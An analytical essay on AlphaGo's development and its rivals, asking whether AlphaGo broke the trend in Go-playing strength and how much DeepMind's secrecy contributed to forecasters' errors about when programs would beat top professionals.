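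The doubters wrongly assumed that the program would be much the same in March, though several of them saw that this was uncertain. Kim made his prediction conditional on the program staying much the same. Yoo Changhyuk pointed out that nobody outside knew how much progress AlphaGo had made, and in the Korean version of his comment he concluded that this made the result hard to predict. The English version omits that conclusion. Ke Jie called the program's ability to improve "the scary part". Cook wondered whether DeepMind had been lucky with ideas that worked the first time or still had room for improvement in the five months after October. Baudis thought another breakthrough since then was possible but suspected that it would take much longer.

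In a discussion of AlphaGo's chances on 1 February, Huang said he was not allowed to reveal its current strength before the match. He pointed only to its published results against other programs. Baudis was unimpressed, because those programs were also bad at the complicated fights he had in mind and would not have exposed the same weakness in AlphaGo.

Lee Changho reasoned that DeepMind would not have challenged Lee Sedol unless it thought it had a chance. Hassabis had said he was "quietly confident", and one list member took this to mean that DeepMind already had a version at least as strong as Lee. But DeepMind stood to gain a great deal of publicity even from a defeat, so the challenge alone was weak evidence of AlphaGo's strength.

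The recent progress of other programs was better evidence. According to DeepMind's own graph, AlphaGo needed to gain about 1⅓ grades after October to match the top professionals. Facebook's program had just gained two or three ranks on KGS in a few months, with far fewer people working on it. Progress is usually harder near the top, and a KGS rank is not exactly equal to a grade on DeepMind's scale, but given what the public knew in January, a gain of 1⅓ grades in five months was quite possible. Hajin Lee's even odds were about right for someone who weighed both the faults in the October games and the time since then. Predicting that Lee Sedol would win was also reasonable, but giving AlphaGo a 5 percent chance, or saying flatly that it was "not going to happen", made too little allowance for the improvements DeepMind might have made since October.

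Baudis was also partly right about how Lee might win. He had advised steering the game into a confusing fight, such as a long capturing race, where he expected AlphaGo to collapse as other programs did. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was an unexpected play in the centre. AlphaGo handled the resulting position badly and resigned after 180 moves. AlphaGo still had the weakness in March, but Lee exploited it only once in five games. DeepMind later reported that a version with more training answered move 78 correctly.

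## Later versions and how fast others caught up, 2016–2018

AlphaGo's next games against professionals after Seoul were anonymous. On 29 December 2016 an account called Magister began beating professionals on Tygem, an online Go server. It changed its name to Master the next day and moved to another server, FoxGo, on 1 January. By 4 January it had played 60 games against professionals, including many of the world's best, and won them all.

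Many players suspected that the account was a program because it hardly rested between games. Gu Li, a 9 dan professional and co-founder of FoxGo, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first person to beat it. After the 59th win, Aja Huang of DeepMind revealed in the server's chatroom that he was operating the account, and Hassabis confirmed on 4 January that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. Ke Jie, who lost three of the games, had known in advance.

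Forty-five of the games ended in resignation and one on time. Of the other 14, Master won two by half a point. In two games Huang's side entered a move that AlphaGo had not chosen, and AlphaGo still won both. But nearly all the games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, which suits a program better than a person. A player with a 95 percent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row about once in 22 attempts. The streak is therefore good evidence that Master led its average opponent by at least roughly 500 Elo points, but little evidence of how much larger the lead was.

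DeepMind hid less this time than in 2015. Anyone could watch the games live, and DeepMind kept only the player's identity secret, for six days. But anonymity offered the same protection as a private match. If Master had lost badly, DeepMind could have abandoned the account without explaining whose it was.

### Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero

Master played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a formal match in Wuzhen, China, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. It won 3–0, the first game by half a point and the others by resignation. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that Ke was playing perfectly according to AlphaGo's evaluation. Ke resigned that game after 155 moves. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match.

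On 18 October 2017 DeepMind announced a stronger program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself, not from human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It had one network instead of two, which gave both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. It used no rollouts, and its input was the stones on the board, without the added facts about liberties and ladders.

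The training used the search as a teacher. In each position the program ran a tree search, which usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network then learned to predict the search's preferences and the eventual winner, by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first term is the old value-network error. In the second, π is the share of simulations that the search gave to a move, p is the network's probability for that move, and the sum runs over all moves. In the earlier invented example, the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and the search then gave them 70, 24 and 6 of its 100 simulations. Training would push the probabilities towards 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06. The next search would start from these improved probabilities and produce a better target, and the cycle would repeat.

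After three days of training, Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it beat Master 89–11. The ratings below come from the *Nature* paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

| Version | First public result | Elo | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | January 2016 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
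| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Master's lead of 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee implies about one loss in 630 games. DeepMind also put the difference at three handicap stones, but cautioned that the advantage would not carry over to games against top humans. The hardware column lists only what each version used during play. Zero needed only four chips to choose its moves because it had already played millions of training games, which took far more computing power.

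Some form of Zero almost certainly existed when Master played Ke Jie. *Nature* received the Zero paper on 7 April 2017, 46 days before the first game in Wuzhen. The 40-day version may not have been finished by then, since authors can add results during review. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero, except that it began with human games and kept the rollouts and the added Go knowledge. DeepMind therefore had the central method by December 2016, almost ten months before publishing it.

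Outsiders knew part of this in May. Silver spoke about the new version at the conference in Wuzhen, and the American Go E-Journal called it "self-trained" in a headline. But outsiders did not know that DeepMind had a program that needed no human games, and they had reason to think they were watching its best program.

*Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper 194 days after receiving it, compared with 77 days for the first AlphaGo paper. Peer review accounts for much of this delay, but DeepMind could have released a draft earlier. It did so with its AlphaZero paper in December 2017, a year before the journal version appeared. AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

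### The rivals

By then several other programs could beat professionals. The table lists an early result showing each program's strength, though the program may have reached that strength earlier.

| Program | Developer | Result | Resources | Use of DeepMind's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, with the media company Dwango | Won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, 9 dan, November 2016 | One machine with 4 GPUs during play | Policy and value networks, as in the 2016 paper |
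| Fine Art | Tencent | Beat Ke Jie in fast online play, November 2016; beat Ryo Ichiriki, 7 dan, in a formal even game, March 2017 | A large company's research team | Same broad design as the 2016 paper |
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | Third in a tournament of leading programs, April 2018 | Volunteers' own computers | Copied the method of the 2017 paper |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | Beat four leading Korean professionals 14–0, announced May 2018 | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | Reimplemented AlphaZero |
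| KataGo | David Wu | Surpassed ELF OpenGo, May–June 2019 | Fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days | The 2017 method, with improvements |

These results are not equally good evidence. Cho was 60 and past his best, and he won the match 2–1. Fine Art's first wins over Ke came in fast games, where a program has an advantage, so March 2017, when it beat Ichiriki, is a safer date for when it reached professional strength. By January 2018 it could give Ke two stones and win. Leela Zero's third place shows how it compared with other programs, but not directly how it would do against people. ELF OpenGo beat an April 2018 version of Leela Zero 198–2.

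Training KataGo took 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or at most about 80 GPU-weeks, while AlphaGo's three main training stages in 2015 took a little over 200. Chips had become much faster in the meantime, so the saving in computation was smaller than the saving in GPU time. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the GPU time of ELF OpenGo, which used chips of the same generation. One programmer with access to a modest cluster could now use a method that had required a company like Google.

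### DeepMind's lead in October 2015

Zen's win over Cho came a little over 13 months after the Fan Hui match. Zen had probably reached AlphaGo Fan's strength some months earlier, since Cho, even at 60, was a harder opponent than Fan Hui. Thirteen months is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of AlphaGo's lead.

A lower estimate starts from Zen19X, the experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. DeepMind's graph put AlphaGo Fan at about 7⅔ dan. If the two scales match and Zen gained one grade every six months, it would have caught up by about May 2016, seven months after the match. Facebook's program had just been improving much faster than that. This estimate is optimistic because a brief peak against online amateurs may overstate how Zen would have done against professionals.

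DeepMind was thus perhaps 7 to 13 months ahead in October 2015, more likely in the upper half of that range. AlphaGo must have been that strong somewhat before Fan Hui arrived in London, which adds a little to the lead.

But rivals had DeepMind's help. Zen's developers had the *Nature* paper for almost ten of those 13 months. The paper showed that a value network worked on the full board, and how to keep it from memorising its training games. It also made the work easier to fund. Dwango announced its support for Zen in early March 2016, about a month after the paper came out, and Tencent began Fine Art that spring.

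Without the paper, they would probably have needed longer, but the dates cannot show by how much. The idea of a value network was already public, and Facebook had the other main components, but a team that trained a value network on human games might have run into the memorising problem and given up.

How long others took to catch up also depends on who chose to compete. Facebook had one of the best public programs in January 2016 but announced nothing comparable to DeepMind's later versions until May 2018. That delay is weak evidence that Facebook needed more than two years to build one, since its researchers may have been working on other things.

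The lag behind AlphaGo Zero also depends on the starting date. Facebook announced ELF OpenGo about six and a half months after DeepMind published Zero, but almost 13 months after *Nature* received the paper. Facebook could not read the method for the first half of those 13 months. It is also uncertain whether ELF OpenGo was as strong as Zero, because DeepMind never released Zero for others to play against.

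### Shin Jinseo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He had lost to Master in January 2017, when he was a 6 dan, and was one of the four professionals ELF OpenGo beat in 2018.

This time Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, plus overtime at 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during Shin's turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, the stones and extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

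| Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | KataGo won by resignation |
| 19 July | 299 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game to KataGo. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) presented the loss as another failure by the best human player to get past AI. At that point, Shin thought that winning even one game would be hard. He won the second game in 4 hours and 50 minutes, which was the first official win over KataGo, according to *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (서울신문, 2026).

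Shin planned to protect the lead the stones gave him. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that at one point in the middle of the game he had thought he was losing. In the deciding game he again avoided fights and concentrated on secure territory. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits this approach for the win.

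Some English-language coverage made the result sound like a win on equal terms. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline and calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. But Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, had beaten KataGo without a handicap in 14 of 15 games in 2023, using a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. His wins revealed a specific weakness and don't show how strong KataGo is in ordinary games.

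On computer-go.info's scale, a two-stone handicap is worth 1½ grades, so if the match was even, KataGo was about that much stronger than the best human under these time limits. Three games are too few to settle whether it was even, because a player with a 30 percent chance in each game would still win such a match 22 percent of the time. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's view that KataGo had previously dominated professionals at two stones, and reports that most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose.

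With equal thinking time, the gap would probably be larger than 1½ grades. In 2014 the best programs were about 3½ grades below the top professionals. Twelve years later, the top professional needed a two-stone handicap and far more thinking time to beat a program that anyone can download.

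## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

The dispute over whether AlphaGo broke the trend began as soon as DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the result was at least a decade ahead of trend. Before the match in Seoul, Miles Brundage argued that much of the jump would disappear once DeepMind's hardware, data and staff were taken into account. Others, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, later pointed out that Go programming had attracted little money until one rich company took it up.

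Yudkowsky's figure of a decade has a weak basis because he took it from the *Nature* paper, where "at least a decade away" described opinion rather than a measured trend. Bostrom reported in 2014 that Go programs were improving by one dan a year, a trend that pointed to an earlier date.

### A small change and a large result

Yudkowsky has a better argument, which does not depend on the number of years. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation relative to previous AI technology" and still broke the trend in Go strength. A program with 19 of the 20 insights that a later one needs need not play 95 percent as well, because the 19 may add little strength without the last. Someone who follows the ideas and the hardware could therefore see steady progress until results suddenly jumped.

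In January 2016, Bostrom called Google's technology "very much continuous" with the work of the previous several years, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016). Yudkowsky would agree, but he argues that continuous technology can still produce a discontinuous result.

DeepMind's measurements give him some support. Silver and colleagues put policy networks of different accuracy into AlphaGo's search and played each resulting program against the standard one, whose network predicted 55.4 percent of human moves. The program with a network that predicted 47.6 percent won only 15 percent of its games, which put it about 300 Elo points below the standard program. Two programs with networks that predicted 54.7 percent won 34 and 40 percent, which put them 115 and 70 points below. Those two networks were equally accurate, so luck or some other factor must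 also have affected the results. Still, a difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy seems to have changed playing strength by a third to a half of an amateur dan. An outsider who watched accuracy rise slowly in 2015 could easily have underestimated how much it would improve AlphaGo's play.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero. He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance gradually through many contributions from many groups. The new program had discarded everything humans had learned about Go and played better as a result, and one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simpler design. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo either, and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Issawiki suggests that Hanson could accept a jump in Go without changing his mind, because Go is one narrow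 task, while a city or a country has to do many things well. This doesn't settle whether there was a jump.

### What the hardware was worth

Brundage started from a set of tests that most press reports had ignored. DeepMind had run the same program on different amounts of hardware, at two seconds a move, and Silver and colleagues published the ratings. (A search thread is one of the parallel searches of the tree.)

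| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The weakest and strongest configurations are 987 points apart. Brundage pointed out that hardware alone had carried the program from amateur to professional level. He also concluded that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. He thought that better hardware might have taken the same program from amateur to superhuman in a single step if DeepMind had begun the project ten or twenty years later, and that the same methods would probably have failed ten or twenty years earlier.

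More than half of the 987 points came from the second GPU, probably because a single one could not keep up with 40 threads that all used the networks. Further doublings added much less. Going from 8 GPUs to the 176 used in the Fan Hui match, about 4½ doublings, added 250 points, or 56 per doubling, while the number of CPUs also grew 25-fold. The largest version won only 53 percent of its games against the match version, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 67 percent, so it may not have been stronger.

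Researchers had seen the same pattern in older programs. In tests of MoGo in 2008 and Pachi in 2011, each doubling of the computation per move added around 100 points, and less as the programs got stronger. Clusters gained less than single machines. Thompson and colleagues later found that computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in Go.

Running AlphaGo on a cluster made the match look much more one-sided. On DeepMind's rating scale, Fan Hui had 2,908 points and single-machine AlphaGo had 2,890, so they were about equal. Based on the ratings, the single machine had about a 2 percent chance of winning all five formal games, compared with about 31 percent for the cluster. With the single machine, the result might well have been 3–2 for either side.

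Still, hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's lead over other programs. Crazy Stone, the strongest of them, ran on 32 CPUs and had a rating of 1,929. Brundage said it would be interesting to run it on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Nobody seems to have done so, but the figures above allow a guess. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 is a little over five doublings. At 56 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would reach about 2,220, and at 100 points about 2,450, still roughly 700 to 900 points behind AlphaGo. This guess ignores AlphaGo's 176 GPUs, which Crazy Stone had no use for. Part of DeepMind's achievement was using neural networks to turn such chips into playing strength.

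The reverse test had a similar result. With both networks removed, AlphaGo fell by 1,433 points to 1,457 on the same single machine, well below Crazy Stone. That drop is larger than the whole range in the table.

The hardware AlphaGo used during play was not wholly out of reach either. Computer-go.info noted in February 2016 that an individual could now hire a thousand processors for two hours, or borrow them from an employer for a weekend. AlphaGo's training and the size of its team were harder for outsiders to match. But no one knows how many Elo points each researcher adds, so Brundage's adjustment for staff can only be rough.

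His remaining adjustment, for data, is now much less persuasive. Brundage wrote that nobody could know how much AlphaGo's strength depended on its collection of human games until DeepMind trained a program without them. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo without using human games, but its training took far more computation. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that one year later, AlphaZero needed an eighth of the computing power to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. OpenAI describes this as a common sequence in AI research, in which a new ability first requires a great deal of computation and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. A graph of Go strength for a fixed amount of computing would therefore show a smaller rise in October 2015 and more progress in the following years.

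To judge how clever DeepMind's ideas were, one has to subtract from AlphaGo's jump in strength what any program would have gained from the same machines. But a forecaster in 2014 who wanted to know when a professional would lose had to predict the machines and the team as well as the ideas, so the unadjusted jump is the right one for that purpose.

### The gap in years of earlier progress

Dividing AlphaGo's lead by the yearly gain of earlier programs converts it to years. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 2,890 − 1,929 = 961 points on a single machine and by 3,140 − 1,929 = 1,211 points on the cluster. Silver and colleagues equate a 230-point lead, which gives a 79 percent chance of winning, with roughly one dan grade on KGS, so the cluster led by about 5¼ dan grades.

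The yearly gain is harder to estimate because it depends on the period measured. At the end of 1997, HandTalk beat two of three young trainees from Taiwan who gave it 11 stones. Computer-go.info rates that performance at about 6 kyu, and the best conventional programs still had that rank on KGS in 2006. Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 and 6 dan in 2012, which was still the highest rank DeepMind listed for rival programs in 2015. From 6 kyu to 6 dan is 11 grades, so programs gained an average of 1.83 grades a year from 2006 to 2012 (11/6), but only 0.61 a year from 1997 to 2015 (11/18).

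The last column of the table uses a different measure of the lead, explained below it.

| Basis for the earlier rate | Gain per year | One machine, in years | Cluster, in years | Cluster, judged by games against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | 1.83 grades (422 points) | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Bostrom's estimate | 1 grade (230 points) | 4.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 1997–2015 | 0.61 grades (141 points) | 6.8 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
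| Thompson and colleagues, since the 1970s | 84 points | 11.4 | 14.4 | 5.9 |
| 2011–2015 | 0.25 grades (58 points) | 16.7 | 21.1 | 8.7 |

The same cluster was therefore anywhere from about 1 to 21 years ahead of the trend. A trend starting in 2012 would show no progress before AlphaGo, so the number of years ahead could not be calculated. The row for Thompson and colleagues is the least reliable, because they converted ranks to Elo with a different formula from DeepMind's and included AlphaGo itself in their average.

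The rating scale matters as much as the starting year. DeepMind's ratings place Fan Hui 979 points, or more than four grades, above Crazy Stone. But the two never played each other in these tests and are linked only through AlphaGo. If AlphaGo was unusually good at beating other programs, the scale exaggerates the gap between those programs and every human. The handicap games against professionals suggest that it does. They put the best public programs at about 5½ dan and Fan Hui at 6⅔, a gap of little more than one grade. AlphaGo's 8–2 score against Fan Hui puts the cluster version about one grade above him, at 7⅔. Its lead over the public programs is then 2⅙ grades, less than half of the 5¼ that the Elo ratings imply.

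This lower figure is better for judging the surprise, because the forecasts were about beating people. It rests on ten games and an uneven handicap record, so it could be wrong by a grade. With this figure and Bostrom's rate, which was in print in 2014, AlphaGo was about two years ahead of trend. With DeepMind's ratings instead, it would be about five years ahead.

### How AI Impacts measures a break

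AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's work on Go, describes its standard procedure for such questions in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each new record, a researcher divides the progress since the previous record by the past rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure that has been growing by two units a year goes from 600 units to 800 in five years. At that rate, the 200 units are worth 100 years of progress, so the break is 95 years. The group calls a break substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

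Subtracting the elapsed time matters for Go because progress had almost stopped before AlphaGo. Under this procedure, a century's worth of progress made all at once after a century of stagnation does not count as a break. If 2006 to 2012 is the earlier trend and Zen's 6 dan in 2012 is the previous record, the cluster's 1,211 points equal 2.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. About three years had passed, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing. AlphaGo was about as strong as Go programs would have been if the trend of the early Monte Carlo years had continued, which is why Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation came so close.

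A researcher could fairly object that the early trend had ended by 2015. AI Impacts lets the researcher choose a new starting point whenever the best guess about the trend changes, and the past rate is then the average between the first and last records in the chosen period. In ambiguous cases like Go, much of the answer depends on the choice of starting point. AlphaGo easily passes the ten-year threshold if we use DeepMind's ratings and the slow rate of 2011–2015, but it falls short in every row of the table if we judge it by games against people.

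The group also asks whether a break is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. A new point that falls off the trend line is less surprising if the earlier data are sparse or fit no consistent curve. AlphaGo would probably fail this test, because the Go record has stalls, results from very unequal hardware, and two rating systems that disagree by a factor of two.

The record is much cleaner for chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the yearly ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association and found no jump of ten or more years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The biggest jump was four years, in 2008, when the association moved to faster computers and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Both seem to have contributed, since other rating lists whose hardware had not changed also show a jump around then.

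Chess is an imperfect comparison. The Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware, so its list excludes special machines like Deep Blue. A similar list for Go would have left out the 1,202-processor cluster, and perhaps AlphaGo altogether, since DeepMind never released it. The smooth chess curve shows how software for ordinary computers improved, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a large company builds one exceptional system.

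The chess result is compatible with Yudkowsky's general claim that trends sometimes break sharply, which has much stronger examples than AlphaGo. Across 37 technological trends, the project found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and five more worth between ten and a hundred years. Its researchers were looking for such events, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common they are.

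### A small field and a rich newcomer

Christiano accepts that there was a jump and explains what made it possible. Before DeepMind, individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs. Nobody stood to earn much from a stronger program, so cheap improvements could go unmade for years. When a company with money and skilled staff took up the problem, it made many of them at once. In an industry where firms already compete for large profits, someone would usually have made each improvement as soon as it became worthwhile, so the leader would seldom get far ahead.

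This fits the three years of near-stagnation before 2015 and also explains Brundage's point about timing. Hardware gets cheaper every year whether or not anyone uses it for Go, so the longer a field goes without serious investment, the bigger the jump when investment comes.

But the method had changed as well as the money. By January 2016, neural networks were already helping small teams improve Zen19X and Facebook's program faster, so part of AlphaGo's lead would have come without a rich newcomer. Many companies could also have afforded AlphaGo's main training runs, but they lacked a team that knew how to use them for Go, and perhaps a reason to try.

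The argument resurfaced online in 2025, when one participant suggested that Go programs had gone almost instantly from useless as training partners to far better than any human. Another objected that Zen had been stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists since 2011, and by 2014 was probably useful even to aspiring professionals. He also thought Lee Sedol would have beaten the AlphaGo of October 2015, and noted that Lee still won a game in March 2016. When someone quoted a summary in which programs went from never having won a professional game to champion in six months, he accepted it as accurate. But it left out the years when programs were level with strong amateurs, which made progress look more abrupt than it was. He added that with a real economic incentive, strong programs would have come earlier and taken longer to get from one level to the next.

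The dates support him on the order of events. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, five years after Zen reached 6 dan. If we use March 2016 instead, getting from 6 dan to superhuman play still took about four years. But Go programs improved little for most of that time, and nearly all the progress came at the end. His claim about incentives is plausible but untested, because we can't observe how Go programs would have developed with more money behind them.

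Google DeepMind's safety researchers took a related position in 2025, assuming that general AI abilities will not jump far as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. AlphaGo is a poor counterexample to this assumption, because the effort behind Go programs did not grow gradually in 2014 and 2015. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the assumption, since gradual inputs limit the size of a jump only if no single missing piece would greatly increase a system's abilities. Critics of Christiano also object that an industry may compete hard over one kind of system while paying little attention to the one that turns out to matter.

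### Progress inside DeepMind

All of this concerns what outsiders could see. Issawiki raises the questions of whether there was also a jump within DeepMind, how many designs the team tried, and how good the second-best one was. If the team discarded a long series of slightly weaker programs, its own progress was gradual. No dated record of AlphaGo's strength before the Fan Hui match appears to be public, so there is only indirect evidence.

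Some of the evidence suggests that AlphaGo came from repeated small improvements. Silver and colleagues report running the training sequence twice. On the second pass, they used the value network to steady the policy network's self-play training, which gave "a small performance boost". They also tested networks of several sizes and with different inputs, and many of these played only a little worse than the final choice.

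Other evidence suggests that AlphaGo improved in larger steps. The value network took one week to train and added 474 points, about two dan. If the rest of AlphaGo was ready by then, the program may have improved by two dan in little more than a week. The first value network was probably worse than the final one, though, in which case the gain came in stages.

The published ratings allow a rough timeline. In December 2014, DeepMind's public achievement was a network that predicted moves without search. Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo's policy network, which was about as accurate, at 1,517 when used without search.

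| Date | Version | Elo | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Policy network alone | About 1,500 | |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3,140 | About 170 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Just under 120 |
| December 2016 | AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Just under 120 |

If these figures are roughly right, DeepMind's programs improved at similar rates before the Fan Hui match in October 2015 and in the 15 months after it. Both rates would be well over 1,000 points a year, compared with 422 for public programs in their best years. The match would then be part of a new, much steeper trend.

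Four data points can miss jumps between them, and DeepMind may have had a stronger program in December 2014 than the network it published. Games between related programs also inflate the later ratings, and the hardware changed from row to row. But the inflation would have to be very large to account for the whole increase over the earlier rate of progress. Under AI Impacts' rules, a researcher would stop recording separate breaks after several consecutive results like these and start a new trend.

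## How much secrecy explains, and what carries over to AI labs in 2026

In the spring of 2014 Coulom guessed that a program might need ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. AlphaGo needed about two, so his guess was about eight years too long. DeepMind kept the win over Fan Hui quiet for 110 days, which is less than 4 percent of eight years. Secrecy doesn't explain even that much of the error, because forecasters had put the date too late, and announcing the win late made their forecasts look slightly better.

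The effect is larger for a forecast about Fan Hui himself. On computer-go.info's scale, the best public programs were about 1⅙ grades weaker than him in October 2015. A forecast using Bostrom's rate of one dan a year would have had them catching up around the end of 2016. AlphaGo beat him 14 months before that, but the public heard about it only ten months before, so the delay made the forecast's error look about a quarter smaller than it was.

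DeepMind kept other things quiet for longer. After its move-prediction paper of December 2014, it published nothing for 13 months about the strength of the program it was building. Outsiders did not know how many people were working on it, how much hardware they had, or that a value network worked on the full board, all of which a forecaster needed to know.

The secrecy also meant that the news was already out of date when it was announced. AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points in the 152 days between its last formal game with Fan Hui and its first with Lee Sedol. If it improved at a steady rate, by the day of the announcement it was about 430 points stronger than the version in the *Nature* paper and would have beaten that version in about 92 percent of games. Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, quotes Lee as expecting to win "by a near landslide",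 based on how the older version had played against Fan Hui.

### Three other timetables

If DeepMind had announced the score in the week of the match, programmers and professionals would have been just as astonished, but in October. Coulom would not have speculated to Wired in December about what Google might reveal. Forecasters would have had five months instead of six weeks to think about the Lee Sedol match, but they would have been studying the same five games. An early announcement would have helped them predict the March result only if DeepMind had followed it with news of the program's progress. Such news seems to have moved Hajin Lee to even odds.

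Monthly reports of AlphaGo's strength from December 2014 would have made far more difference. Its rating started near 1,500 and rose by an average of about 170 points a month between then and October 2015. At that pace, it would have passed Crazy Stone, the best public program on DeepMind's list, in early March 2015 and reached about 2,180 by mid-April. A reader who extended the line would have expected AlphaGo to reach Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 in late August and Lee's rating of roughly 3,600 around the end of the year.

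That is almost exactly right, but the example makes forecasting look easier than it would have been. It assumes steady progress between two known points, and nobody could have placed Fan Hui on this scale before he had played. Real reports would probably have shown uneven progress, especially when DeepMind added the value network. A cautious reader might have halved the rate and predicted that AlphaGo would reach Lee's level in September 2016. That prediction would have been half a year late, while Coulom's guess was eight years late.

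Chess offers some support for this kind of forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers who wrote a standard AI textbook plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. In 1995 they extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Most other forecasts about AI have done badly, and the paper suggests this is partly because there was no widely accepted measure of what people were trying to predict. Go had such a measure in the KGS ranks, but if the timeline above is roughly right, the strongest program was missing from those ranks from the spring of 2015.

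Facebook let its program play on KGS, where anyone could follow its rank, and this was close to monthly reporting. Judging by what Coulom told Wired, those results convinced him that the method worked, but not that a win would come early.

By announcing AlphaGo in January 2016, DeepMind made the result in Seoul less surprising than if it had said nothing until the match in March. The public would then have met AlphaGo as an unknown program playing one of the best players in the world. In October 2015 the best public programs were 3½ grades below the top professionals and AlphaGo was 1⅓ below them, so the announcement revealed 2⅙ of the 3½ grades, about 60 percent. Most forecasters still picked Lee, but they were wrong only about the remaining 40 percent. Without the announcement, even odds would have been hard to justify, and a 5 percent chance for AlphaGo would have looked generous.

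### Secrecy's share of the error

A rough division of Coulom's eight years starts from what he could have worked out in October 2015 with public information only.

| Basis for the date | When a program beats a top professional | Error still left |
|---|---|---|
| Coulom's guess in 2014 | Spring 2024 | 8 years |
| Handicap games up to October 2015, at one dan a year | Spring 2019 | 3 years |
| What happened | March 2016 | None |

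Public evidence could therefore have removed five of the eight years of error without any help from DeepMind. The other three came from progress that was faster than the public trend, and monthly ratings would have revealed most of it. On these figures, secrecy explains at most three-eighths of the error, all of it due to hidden progress inside DeepMind rather than the 110-day delay in announcing the win.

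The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Go programs had barely improved for three years, so a forecaster who took the slowdown seriously might have assumed half a dan a year. At that rate, the win would have come in late 2022, and hidden progress would have to explain a gap of six and a half years. The smaller gap implied by the faster rate seems a better estimate, because the move-predicting networks of December 2014 had already given people a reason to expect faster progress. But Bostrom used the faster rate and arrived at about 2024.

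Both figures are also upper limits because the last three years are also when the trend broke, so the two explanations overlap. Secrecy also cannot explain why Coulom said ten years. DeepMind may have had little to reveal at the time of his interview, since its first paper on move prediction came out more than half a year later. Secrecy mainly explains why people did not correct such forecasts during 2015.

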